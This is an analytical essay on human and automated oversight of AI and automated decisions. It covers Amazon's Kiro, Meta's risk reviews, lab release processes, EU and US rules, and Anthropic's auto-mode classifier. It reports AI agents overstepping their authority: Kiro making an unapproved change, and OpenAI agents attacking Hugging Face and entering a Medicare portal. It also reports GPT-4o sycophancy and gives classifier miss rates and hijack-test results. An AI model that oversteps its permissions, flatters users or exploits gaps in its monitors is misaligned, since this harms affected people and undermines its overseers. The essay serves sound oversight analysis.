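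Gizmodo, citing the Financial Times, reports that two people would normally have had to approve a change like this. But staff treated Kiro as an extension of the engineer using it, who had broader permissions than most, so Kiro could make the change without a second person's approval. *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December* quotes Amazon as replying that Kiro asks for authorisation by default and that the incident was "a user access control issue".

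Amazon and its critics may disagree about whether this was an AI failure, but they describe much the same gap. The maker-checker rule applies to people, and the agent was treated as part of a person who was exempt from it. An exemption that is reasonable for an experienced engineer typing a few commands may not be for software acting in her name. A company could give each agent its own identity with a lower authority limit than its user's. Here, that would have made the existing approval rule apply, with no need for a new one.

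### Meta's automated risk reviews

Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, has reduced the number of product risk reviews that people decide. These reviews assess whether a planned feature might violate users' privacy, harm children or spread harmful content. Until 2025, human reviewers did almost all of this work, and a product team needed their approval to release a feature to billions of users.

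Allyn and Bond (2025), in *Meta plans to replace humans with AI*, reported from internal documents that Meta planned to automate up to 90% of risk assessments. A product team would complete a questionnaire about its project and in most cases receive an "instant decision" listing the risks and the requirements it had to meet. The team itself would then confirm that it had met them. People would no longer review projects by default, but they would still review some, including those with new kinds of risk.

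Meta replied that it was automating only low-risk decisions and that it audited its systems' decisions. Judging by the documents, it was also considering automation in sensitive areas, including risks to young people and AI safety. Rob Sherman, Meta's deputy chief privacy officer, objected to the coverage in an interview reported by IAPP, the association of privacy professionals. "AI is not making risk decisions at Meta," he said. He confirmed the questionnaire and the instant decision, but said that the system applied rules people had written in advance and sent anything it flagged or could not handle to a person.

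Sherman's statement and the leaked documents are easier to reconcile than they seem. Someone who writes a rule about deleting data makes a decision, which the software then applies to thousands of projects that the writer has never seen. At Cigna, too, people wrote the list that determined which claims the software marked for denial. Whether this counts as human control depends on how well the rules fit later cases and on who notices when they don't.

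The new process also changes who can start an escalation. The product team describes its own project, and the software judges the risk from that description. A team that does not realise its feature reveals users' locations may leave this out, and the software would then have nothing to flag. Zvika Krieger, who was Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, told Allyn and Bond that most product managers and engineers are not privacy experts and that Meta does not judge them mainly on privacy. Meta judges product teams partly on how quickly they launch. Krieger said some self-assessments at Meta had already become box-checking exercises that missed significant risks.

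Fama and Jensen argued for separate ratification to prevent this conflict. But the old process had a drawback too, because experts spent hours on forms for routine updates. Katie Harbath, who worked on public policy at Facebook for a decade, argued that a company that wants both speed and quality will need more AI because people can only do so much, but she also wanted people to check the systems. If the software can separate routine updates from risky ones, human reviewers could spend longer on the risky ones.

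In October 2025, Meta cut more than 100 jobs in its risk organisation. The Week's *Meta layoffs* (2025) reports that AI would review low-risk updates, which people would audit later, while people would still review high-risk or novel products. Meta therefore used some of the time that automation saved to reduce staff. We cannot tell whether each difficult case got more attention or less without knowing how many reviewers remained and how many such cases they received.

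By March 2026, Meta no longer described AI as a tool for low-risk cases only. In *How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review*, Protti (2026), Meta's chief compliance and privacy officer for product, writes that AI does a first pass in most cases, while experts double-check for accuracy and concentrate on new and high-impact problems. Protti says the aim is to make manual processes "the fallback — not the default". The system also fills in forms, looks up legal requirements and scans proposals for problems while engineers are still writing the code. A team that finds a risk at that stage can change the design more cheaply than it could after building the feature.

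Protti claims that the programme is faster and more accurate, but gives no error rates. He also does not say whether an expert checks every first pass before launch or only a sample, which makes a large difference when Meta conducts tens of thousands of reviews a year. Suppose Meta conducts 30,000 reviews, automates 90% of them, and misses a serious risk in 1% of the automated ones. Auditors who re-examined a random 5% of the automated reviews would find about 14 of the 270 missed risks, even if they made no mistakes. Such an audit can measure how often the system fails, but it would leave the other 256 risks for users, journalists or regulators to find.

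According to the 2025 documents, decisions about Meta's products and data in the European Union would stay with its headquarters in Ireland. If the Irish reviewers kept more manual review, Meta could compare what they caught with what the automated system caught in the same products elsewhere. The comparison would be rough because European law sets different requirements, but it would be better evidence than a general claim of better outcomes.

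In November 2026, Meta employees told the Guardian that the company's AI content moderation systems were removing posts they should have left up, especially in languages other than English. *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that one employee repeatedly tried to contact certain teams about a problem and found that Meta had disbanded them. Some surviving teams had half or two-thirds of their former staff.

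Meta answered that in its latest tests the newer systems made 13% fewer enforcement mistakes than people and found 10% more violations. Both accounts could be accurate, because a system can make fewer mistakes on average while its unusual mistakes become harder to correct once the people who understood those cases have left. The same thing could happen in product risk reviews, though the complaint is not evidence about them. A rule that escalates novel cases to experts works only while the company keeps enough experts to handle them.

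### Who decides on a model release

AI laboratories face a similar choice before they release a model, and the leading ones have written down who makes it. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers capabilities that could cause severe harm, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. A Safety Advisory Group of senior staff reviews the test results and safeguards, then makes a recommendation to the chief executive, who decides or designates someone else to decide. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the process, and the board can reverse the decision. Axios reported in August 2026 that OpenAI would rewrite its safety rules, so these arrangements may change.

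Under the 2025 versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, staff compiled reports on a model's capabilities and safeguards, and the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decided together whether to proceed. They had to report their decision to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that elects some of the directors. Version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, reorganised the policy around published Risk Reports and safety roadmaps. Semafor reported that it also dropped Anthropic's pledge to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate, and that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

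Both arrangements separate the people who assess a model from those who approve it, but the person with the final say also runs the company that wants to sell it. Unlike Prim's CFO refusing an invoice, a chief executive who refuses a model delays his own strategy. The board is a more independent check, though it depends on what managers choose to tell it. Anthropic's 2026 change affects the decision regardless of who makes it, because the same safety evidence could now lead to a pause or a release depending on how close competitors are.

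### GPT-4o, released despite testers' unease

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic. The updated model flattered users and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published by OpenAI a week later, explains the decision to release it.

The update had done well in OpenAI's standard evaluations, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. But some expert testers had reported that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. They raised concerns about its tone and style but did not mention sycophancy, and OpenAI had no launch test that measured it. OpenAI chose to rely on the favourable numbers over the testers' impressions, and later called this the wrong decision.

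The testers had time to try the model, and their doubts reached the people who made the decision, but those people gave the doubts too little weight. Speed had little to do with this failure. The framework for severe risks was also of little help, since a flattering tone is not one of the dangerous capabilities it covers.

The favourable numbers were also not fully independent of the training. OpenAI had trained the update partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it believed that this had weakened the training signal that held sycophancy in check. It then tested the update partly by seeing whether users liked it. People often like flattery, at least at first, so the sycophancy that the training had encouraged was likely to improve the trial's results. The expert testers drew on a different source of information, their own sense of how the model ought to behave.

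Blocking every update that makes testers uneasy would stop many harmless ones if, for example, testers felt that something was off about half of all updates and only one in 20 turned out badly. OpenAI published no figures for either rate, but it did promise to treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch, even on the basis of impressions and even when user trials look good. In Sah and Stiglitz's terms, this turns the testers from advisers into another level of the hierarchy.

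OpenAI limited the damage by acting quickly. By Sunday 27 April, two days after the release, staff could see that the model was not behaving as intended. They changed its instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. However, people had already received advice from the model and may have acted on it.

### GPT-6.1 Astra, shelved before release

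In September 2026, OpenAI shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, after the model did not reliably stay within the scope it was permitted to work in during internal tests. Reuters reported the decision on 28 September, citing the Wall Street Journal.

This time the evidence was a test result about a specific failure, which is harder to dismiss than an impression about tone. Delay was also easier to reverse than releasing the model, because OpenAI can release a shelved model later if it fixes the problem, while customers may already have connected a released one to their e-mail and databases.

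The two decisions differ in too many ways to prove that OpenAI's approval process improved in 17 months. An agent that exceeds its authority could do far more damage than a chatbot that flatters people. OpenAI was also under unusual pressure in September, because its agents had attacked another company in July and it had just paused training of its most capable models. A board or chief executive who would have approved the release in a quieter month might well have refused it then. The September decision does show that an internal test can stop a planned release at a company with strong commercial reasons to go ahead.

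But a release decision controls only what customers receive. Agents can act on outside systems while a laboratory is still testing them, before anyone has asked the chief executive to approve anything.

### How long people took to notice and report

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, during an evaluation of their cyber abilities, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company found on 20 July that its agents had probably been responsible, and then moved to contain them. In another case, on 18 June, an agent gained access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI knew of this in August and reported it to the Australian government on 10 September.

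| | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| Agents acted | 11–13 July | 18 June |
| OpenAI knew of its agents' role | 20 July | August |
| Time from first action to that point | 9 days | 6 to 11 weeks |
| News reached people outside OpenAI | 16 July, from Hugging Face | 10 September, from OpenAI |

OpenAI traced the Hugging Face attack a week after it ended, too late for any approval or escalation to stop it. The first suspicion may have come earlier, since an investigator needs time to rule out other explanations, but Hugging Face had made the attack public four days before OpenAI traced it.

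The volume of material would have made it hard for people to follow the agents as they worked. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, counted more than 70,000 messages and files that about 1,200 agents had exchanged. One person spending 30 seconds on each would need about 580 hours, or more than 14 working weeks, to read them all.

There were two delays in the Medicare case. OpenAI took at least six weeks to learn of the access, and then between 10 and 40 days to tell the government, depending on when in August it found out. Better monitoring might shorten the first delay. The second came after people at OpenAI knew, so it was a matter of ordinary escalation within a company. OpenAI may have spent some of that time establishing what had happened and what the agent had seen. But the people who run a health portal may need to act before the investigation is complete, and they can't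 act until someone tells them.

These delays are much longer than those in trading. Citigroup's trader cancelled the mistaken order within about 15 minutes, and Knight's staff knew almost at once that something was wrong. Both firms were losing their own money, so the error appeared in their positions. When an agent enters somebody else's system, the company running the agent may see no loss, and the first person able to notice is likely to work for the victim. A laboratory therefore needs a way for outsiders to reach someone at any hour who can stop its agents.

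Like other published failures, these two incidents cannot establish how long detection usually takes.

### Thirty thousand agents at once

Anthropic has reported about 30,000 agents running at once on one of its internal platforms. The 1,200 agents in the Hugging Face case would be about 4% of that number.

Suppose each of the 30,000 agents asked a person for approval once an hour, and each request took 30 seconds to read. Keeping up would take 250 people reading without a break. To keep utilisation at 75% and avoid a long queue, the company would need about 333 people on duty. If the agents ran day and night, it would need about 1,400 staff, each working 40 hours a week. Thirty seconds may be too short, since Hossain's volunteers typically took longer when they had an agent's full details and history.

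The number of agents does not by itself show that people have lost control of them. Many may be running tests or searching documents, which need no approval, and a single engineer may have started hundreds of them for one purpose. The number of their actions that could do lasting harm matters more, and Anthropic's figure does not include that.

A company could instead use software to watch the agents and send only suspicious cases to people. If the software flagged one case for every 1,000 hours of agent work, people would receive 30 cases an hour. If each case took six minutes to review, four people on duty could handle them, and covering nights and weekends as well would take about 17 employees. A large laboratory could afford that, but the reviewers would not see any harm that the software failed to flag.

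## What laws and supervisors require of the human reviewer

Amazon, Meta and the AI laboratories mostly chose for themselves which decisions a person had to approve. In some fields, lawmakers and supervisors have made that choice for companies. Their rules are evidence of what they expect reviewers to be able to do, but not of whether reviewers can do it.

### What the EU AI Act expects of an overseer

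The European Union's AI Act places most of its duties on "high-risk" systems, such as those that rank job applicants or assess creditworthiness. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, the provider (the company that supplies the system) must design it so that people can oversee it effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people who do this job must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly;
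- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- bring the system to a safe halt, with a "stop" button or something similar.

Lawmakers evidently knew about automation bias, but teaching people about it only partly corrected it in Skitka's experiments. A stop button also helps only if someone notices the problem in time and feels entitled to press it, and Knight's staff apparently did not.

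The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the deployer, the company that uses the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If the deployer has reason to think that the system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities without undue delay. It must also keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, though these may not show what the reviewer looked at before agreeing.

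Neither article limits how many cases one person may review or sets a minimum time for each. "Support" could include enough time, but a company might still give one trained and authorised employee 300 decisions an hour and claim to comply. According to an IAPP article, teams often assume that pointing to an organisational chart proves human oversight.

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes a range of possible tests, from simple checklists to expensive studies of whether oversight works. A checklist can confirm that a system has a stop button and that its overseer attended a course, but testing whether the overseer would press the button at the right moment requires observing them handle real or simulated failures. Companies will presumably prefer the checklist if regulators accept it.

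Article 14 has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watch list. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. Separate checks prevent one reviewer from copying the other, but two people comparing the same blurred photographs may still make the same mistake. Lawmakers may exempt police, migration, border and asylum authorities where they consider the two-person check disproportionate.

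These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the AI Omnibus, an amending law, took effect six days earlier and postponed them. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those in products such as medical devices. The Omnibus also weakened a general training duty. Companies had to ensure that staff who work with AI understood it well enough, but now they only have to take measures to support that understanding.

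Article 14 may not apply to many AI agents. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) points out that most agents count as AI systems under the Act but are not necessarily high-risk. An agent that pays Prim's suppliers would probably fall outside the high-risk category, however large the payments. The paper also argues that the Act's approach to oversight is ill-suited to systems designed to work largely without people. The Act's preamble (reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 73*) partly addresses this by calling, where appropriate, for built-in constraints that the system cannot override. Like the hard blocks at Citigroup, these would work even when nobody was monitoring the system.

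### When a score counts as the decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has applied since 2018. It gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that software makes alone if those decisions have legal or similarly serious effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. When a company relies on a contract or consent, the person can still demand human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

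European data protection authorities have said in guidance that a company cannot avoid Article 22 just by having an employee click "approve". The employee must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data.

In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice went further in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving her SCHUFA score, and she asked the agency to explain the score and delete data about her. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its methods, but withheld the weights as a trade secret. It also argued that lenders, not SCHUFA, decided who got a loan.

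The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led to refusal almost every time. The Court reasoned that if only the lender's final step counted as the decision, applicants would be left without an explanation. The agency would not owe them one because it had made no decision, and the lender could not give one because it did not know how the agency had calculated the score.

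This test is harder to apply because it depends on what determined the outcome rather than who signed. A high rate of agreement with the score, like the 97% approval rate for agents' prompts, cannot show whether a lender used her own judgement. It would be more informative to know whether she would have decided differently if the same file had carried a different score.

In 2026, California barred employers from leaving the decision to fire someone to AI alone. Suppose software lists 40 employees for dismissal and a manager approves the list in ten minutes, an average of 15 seconds per person. A human has taken part, but on the Court of Justice's reasoning the software would have made most of the decision. Such a ban protects workers only if courts and regulators examine how managers review the software's recommendations.

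The GDPR rule could change. The AI Omnibus was part of a wider package that also proposes amendments to the GDPR. White & Case wrote after the Omnibus took effect that the EU's institutions were still negotiating those amendments.

### Duties of directors and senior managers

Other laws place duties on people who never see the individual decisions. In Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, directors have a duty of oversight named after the 1996 *Caremark* case. The state's Supreme Court said in 2006 that directors breach this duty if they entirely fail to set up a system for reporting and control, or if they set one up and then consciously ignore it.

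Both *Caremark* tests for director liability require bad faith, so a director who tried to oversee the company but did it badly is usually not liable. The judge in that case called such claims "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" for a plaintiff hoping to win. Knight's directors would probably have passed the first test because the firm had a compliance department, an annual review and a signed certificate, although none of these prevented the loss.

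Later cases have made the duty more demanding for risks central to a business. In 2019, the Delaware Supreme Court allowed a claim against directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose contaminated products had killed three people. Managers had received warnings about contamination, but the board had no committee or regular process for hearing about food safety. In 2023, another Delaware court held that officers, the executives who run a company, also owe a duty of oversight. Courts could easily extend this reasoning to the control of AI agents at a company that depends on them, though the plaintiff would still have to show bad faith.

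Under Britain's Senior Managers regime, which began with banks in 2016, each senior manager has a written statement of his or her responsibilities. If the firm breaks a rule in that area, regulators can act against the manager personally, but they must show that he or she failed to take reasonable steps to prevent it.

In April 2018, the bank TSB moved its customers' accounts to a new computer system, and many customers could not use their accounts properly afterwards. Regulators fined the bank £48.65 million. In 2023, the Prudential Regulation Authority also fined its former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 for not taking reasonable steps to make sure that TSB got enough assurance about whether its main supplier was ready to run the system. Reasonable steps therefore meant questioning the supplier's assurances before the bank acted on them, which a senior executive had the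 time and authority to do, rather than checking every account.

Two American measures from 2026 extend this kind of institutional check to AI laboratories. Illinois passed an audit law for companies that develop the most advanced models. In September, President Trump and six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed a White House accord that covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court.

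An auditor's warning to a board committee might have an indirect legal effect, because it creates a record of what the committee knew. Directors who have never heard about a danger are hard to sue for ignoring it. If a Delaware company's directors received such a warning and did nothing, shareholders would have a better case under the second part of *Caremark*. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise a committee to keep its mandate narrow, which would weaken the committee as a check.

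### What American bank supervisors expect

Banks have used statistical models to approve loans for decades, so their supervisors have had longer to think about who should question a model. In April 2026, three American agencies, including the Federal Reserve, issued *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*. According to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), the guidance replaced a framework that had governed banks' practices since 2011.

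The guidance relies on "effective challenge", which means critical analysis by experts throughout a model's life. They need enough knowledge to criticise the model, enough independence to remain objective, and enough standing in the organisation to get it changed. The last requirement goes beyond the maker-checker rule, because a checker can refuse one payment without being able to change the system that proposed it.

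Challenging the model also makes better use of scarce time than checking each result. If a model scores 200,000 loan applications a year, reviewing each for five minutes would take almost 17,000 hours. A few specialists could spend 1,000 hours on the model and affect every application. Under the Federal Reserve guidance, banks should also consider the combined risk from models that share data or assumptions and so may make the same errors, a risk that most approval rules don't address.

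But the guidance has large gaps. It excludes generative AI (which produces text and other content) and AI agents as "novel and rapidly evolving", and also excludes simple rule-based software. It is not enforceable, and supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, said in *Model Risk Management* (2026) that the agencies planned to ask for information about banks' use of AI, including agents.

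By October, supervisors were asking banks directly what stops AI agents from exceeding their authority, whether people remain involved in important decisions and how the banks could shut an agent down, according to *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026). This Reuters report, published by Khaleej Times, relies on unnamed sources.

On 4 November, the OCC published *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for its examiners named after the federal government's new term for AI. The framework bases risk more on what a system may do than on how advanced it is. In an example quoted in Mayer Brown's *The OCC’s Supervisory Framework For “Super Intelligence”* (2026), a simple rule-based agent that can start transactions may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents.

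Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026) lists reversibility and autonomy among the factors examiners may consider. A bank may also record in advance which actions an agent can take alone and which it must escalate. Mayer Brown notes that examiners may treat an agent going beyond its approved purpose as a control failure, even when the result looks reasonable. This would discourage a bank from judging its controls only by whether anything has gone wrong.

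Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) summarises the framework as emphasising, for the more consequential uses, whether overseers have the information, authority and practical ability to intervene. The phrase "practical ability" comes closer to addressing the problem of queues than Article 14 does. An examiner could use it to apply Besanson's test of whether review comes in time to undo the action.

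But the framework creates no new requirements, and the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against it. The market access rule, by contrast, requires brokers to have automatic limits in place before an order reaches an exchange. American supervisors have so far described good oversight of banks' AI agents without requiring it in comparable detail.

### Whether a required reviewer protects anyone

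*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Ben Green, 2022) examined 41 policies from around the world. Green argued that most of them ask people to do things that research suggests they cannot, such as spotting an algorithm's mistakes and correcting its biases. He also thought the policies could do harm, because a government agency that wants to use a doubtful tool can make it seem acceptable by promising critics that a person will make the final decision, even though that person may rarely change the result.

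Green proposed reversing the burden of proof. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to show with evidence that the algorithm suits the decision and that the planned human oversight works, and let the public examine its case. Few of the rules above require this. Article 14 requires a provider to make effective oversight possible, but it does not expressly require a trial with the people who will oversee the system.

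Cigna's claim denials seem to fit Green's concern. If former employees described the process accurately, doctors responded to state rules requiring their review by signing refusals in bulk, and their signatures made the refusals look like medical judgements. Green's argument is weaker when the realistic alternative is a tired person working without the tool, who may make more mistakes. His survey shows what policies require, but his support for the claim that they make bad tools acceptable is mainly argument and examples. It would take a different study to find out how many tools an agency would have abandoned without the promise of oversight.

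In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compared human operators to the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the driver. She argued that when an automated system fails, blame tends to fall on the nearest human, even if that person had little control, and this protects the system and the company behind it.

A 2018 crash in Arizona fits her description. A self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian while the safety driver was looking at her phone. Federal investigators blamed the driver's inattention, but also Uber's weak safety procedures and poor supervision of its drivers. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber, and the driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment. She had been careless, but Uber had given her the kind of monitoring job in which people reliably lose attention.

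Blame sometimes extends beyond the person closest to the error. Regulators fined Knight and Citigroup after the trading errors, and in TSB's case they also fined a senior executive. Elish's examples show that blame can be misplaced, but like other case reports, they cannot show how often this happens.

The best reply to both critics, illustrated by the TSB fine, is that someone who expects to answer for a failure has a reason to prevent it, and an executive can do much more to prevent it than a reviewer can. A reviewer with 300 requests an hour who fears blame can slow down, refuse more or escalate everything, all of which lengthen someone's queue. The executive can hire more reviewers, cap the agent's spending or delay the launch. In a PRA evaluation published in 2020, about 95% of surveyed firms said that the Senior Managers regime had improved individuals' behaviour. This is weak evidence,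 because firms have reasons to tell their regulator that its rules work, and it does not measure whether fewer things went wrong.

The incentive also weakens if someone else pays. In 2021, Boeing's directors settled a *Caremark* claim over the safety of the 737 MAX for $237.5 million, which their insurers paid. The experiments on accountability also suggest that putting a name on a form does little by itself. The argument better supports naming the person who controls the budget and the limits, which Green could accept, than naming whoever gives the final approval.

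Affected people also need somebody who can reconsider a decision. This takes less work than reviewing every decision. At Cigna's expected appeal rate of 5%, 300,000 denials would lead to 15,000 appeals. Spending twenty minutes on each would take 5,000 hours, a fifth of the time needed to spend five minutes on every denied claim. The person who appeals may also supply facts that were missing from the file, which could help the second reviewer catch errors the first one missed.

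Appeals work only for people who know there is something to contest and have the energy to contest it. Article 26 of the AI Act addresses the first condition by requiring deployers to tell people when a high-risk system makes or assists a decision about them. It is harder for a law to give people the energy to appeal. Even van Terheyden, a physician who could argue about his own test results, lost his first appeal to Cigna.

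## Tests of redesigned review

When people cannot properly review every case that a law or company rule sends them, a company can change which cases reach them and what they see. There are published results for two such designs. In one, software reviews an AI agent's actions first and calls on a person when it gets stuck. In the other, a person and an AI judge each case separately. There is little evidence for sorting cases by risk. Other proposals are untested, including capping reviewers' workload, limiting submissions and requiring new approval when a system's job changes.

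### How auto mode decides

Auto mode, which replaces most permission prompts in Anthropic's coding agent, sends only some actions to its classifier. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that reading and searching files skip the classifier because they change nothing, and edits inside the project folder skip it because the user can inspect and undo them later. The classifier checks the rest, including most shell commands, web requests and changes elsewhere on the computer.

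The review has two stages. The first is a quick yes-or-no check that leans towards blocking. If it objects, the second stage reasons about the action at more length and makes the final decision. Because either stage can let an action through, the pair is a polyarchy in Sah and Stiglitz's sense. As expected of a polyarchy, it passes more good proposals and more bad ones than a single reviewer does.

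| | Safe actions blocked | Real overreach missed | Simulated data leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

Anthropic measured false alarms on 10,000 actions from its employees' sessions, but its experiment with 1,053 testers had no false-alarm figure. The miss rate in the overreach column comes from only 52 real cases in which the agent went beyond what the user wanted, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%.

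If one action in 1,000 is dangerous, the second stage avoids about 780 false alarms for each extra dangerous action it lets through. That is worthwhile if a false alarm takes a few seconds to handle, but not if the dangerous action deletes a customer database.

False alarms cause little disruption here because a block does not end the session. The agent receives the reason and an instruction to look for a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval, or stops if no user is present. At a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, an agent would need about 5,000 safe actions to collect 20 blocks, so false alarms should rarely trigger the limit unless the same rule repeatedly blocks one task.

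However, a persistent agent gets several chances before a person takes over. If each dangerous attempt had an independent 17% chance of passing, at least one of three would pass 43% of the time. The real figure is likely to be lower, because the classifier probably treats similar attempts alike. The person may also be a weak safeguard, since the testers blocked only 13.6% of dangerous commands. People may look harder if they know the classifier has just blocked three attempts, but Anthropic reports no test of this.

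Anthropic's auto mode mainly addresses the problem of decisions arriving faster than a human reviewer can read them. It also tries to keep the classifier's errors independent of the agent's. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the contents of the files it read, so the agent cannot persuade it to make a bad decision. When Anthropic included that material, the classifier did worse on cases of overreach.

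Because of this blinding, the classifier may be unable to tell whether an agent that cancels a job called "abc123" found that name in a search or invented it. The classifier could also miss the leak in Hossain's supplier-note scenario unless the commands showed that the agent had copied raw invoice rows.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but misjudged what the user had agreed to. For example, it treated a request to "clean up" a pull request as permission to overwrite the project's shared history. A human reviewer would have been the user or someone who could ask the user.

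### Auto mode in outside tests and real sessions

Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic strengthened the classifier after seeing some of them, and its overall miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. On attacks Apollo kept secret, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. This is fairly good evidence that the classifier improved in general, not just on the attacks Anthropic had seen.

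A second outside test provides less evidence about the classifier. Trajectory Labs, commissioned by Anthropic, made 720 attempts to hijack the agent with hidden instructions, and none succeeded in auto mode. But the underlying models resisted nearly all the attacks themselves, which left the classifier almost nothing to stop. Even with permission checks switched off, fewer than one attack in 1,000 succeeded.

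In the comparison closest to everyday use, Anthropic looked at flagged sessions and found serious unrequested harm in 2.4% of those in auto mode and 6.3% of those with manual approval. Auto mode also did better at every other severity level Anthropic tested. All the sessions came from accounts that had agreed to share their data.

Nobody assigned these sessions to the two modes at random, and nobody independent of Anthropic graded them. The percentages also depend on how often the safety system flags each kind of session, which Anthropic does not report. If it flagged 1,000 of every 100,000 manual sessions and 3,000 of every 100,000 auto mode sessions, serious harm would appear in 63 manual sessions and 72 auto mode sessions, reversing the result. The true flagging rates may be similar, and auto mode's advantage would then be real. A randomised trial would test this better than more grading.

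Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Its *Configure auto mode* describes how a company can enforce this with rules that block an action or require a person's approval, which apply before the classifier does. Some users also decide for themselves which work to check. An engineer in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* uses auto mode for all his own coding but goes back to checking the agent's output when it reviews a pull request for him.

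### A person and an AI who judge separately

In the hybrid confirmation tree, which Berger and colleagues tested, a person and an AI each decide every case without seeing the other's answer. If they agree, their answer stands. Otherwise, a second person decides. The design is meant to keep errors independent, and it ensures that at least one named person supports every outcome.

Suppose people judge 80% of invoices correctly and the AI judges 85% correctly, with independent errors. Out of 1,000 invoices, the first person and the AI are both right on 680 and both wrong on 30. They disagree on the other 290, and the second person settles 232 of those correctly. The tree judges 912 invoices correctly and needs 1,290 human decisions. Three people voting by majority, with the third voting only when the first two disagree, would judge 896 correctly and need 2,320 human decisions.

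The result changes if errors overlap. In the last column below, the first person and the AI are both wrong about 100 invoices instead of 30, and each additional person is wrong about half of the invoices that the first person gets wrong.

| Arrangement | Correct out of 1,000, independent errors | Correct out of 1,000, overlapping errors |
|---|---|---|
| One person | 800 | 800 |
| AI alone | 850 | 850 |
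| Majority of three people | 896 | 838 |
| Hybrid confirmation tree | 912 | 844 |

With overlapping errors, the tree still beats the three people but falls slightly behind the AI. Berger and colleagues found the same order when they reanalysed six sets of real judgements: two on skin cancer, two on geopolitical forecasts, one on deepfake videos and one on whether defendants would be rearrested. The tree was between 2.3 and 10.4 percentage points more accurate than a majority of three people and needed 28% to 44% fewer human decisions. But the AI alone was more accurate than the tree in all six sets.

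A company that cares only about average accuracy would therefore stop using human reviewers, at least on tasks like these. The tree makes more sense where the law requires a person to decide, or where a hospital already pays for two opinions, as many breast screening programmes do. A company that now uses one reviewer would need more human time, about 29% more in the example with independent errors, because that reviewer would still judge every case from scratch.

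The AI gives a probability, and the company can also choose how high it must be to count as a yes, depending on how much harm each kind of error causes. If the AI's output never counts as a yes, both people have to say yes, which is a hierarchy of two, and if it always does, one person's yes is enough. In all six datasets, at least one setting between these extremes gave both fewer false alarms and fewer misses than the human majority.

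These results all come from combining answers people had already given. Nobody in the study worked as a tiebreaker. A real tiebreaker would know the case was disputed, and might take more care over it or guess which answer came from the machine and side with it. A live trial could also show whether first reviewers become less careful once they know an AI is judging every case too.

### Sorting by risk and reversibility

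Auto mode lets edits inside a project through because users can undo them. Many proposals apply this test of reversibility to every action an agent takes. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, would leave low-risk, reversible actions to automated rules, much as Zeltser does. It recommends human review for actions that are high-impact, irreversible or novel, that affect outsiders, or that the system is unsure about. Singapore's model framework for AI agents lists similar triggers for human approval.

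Sorting addresses two assumptions, because fewer cases reach the reviewer and those that do have the shortest reversibility windows. The closest to a direct test comes from Yan's experiment, in which a model sorted the requests for one group before they saw them. Sorting spared these participants almost half of the requests, but they blocked slightly less overreach than people who saw every action. This suggests that sorting saves time without making people more discerning, although a longer session might have shown a benefit from less fatigue.

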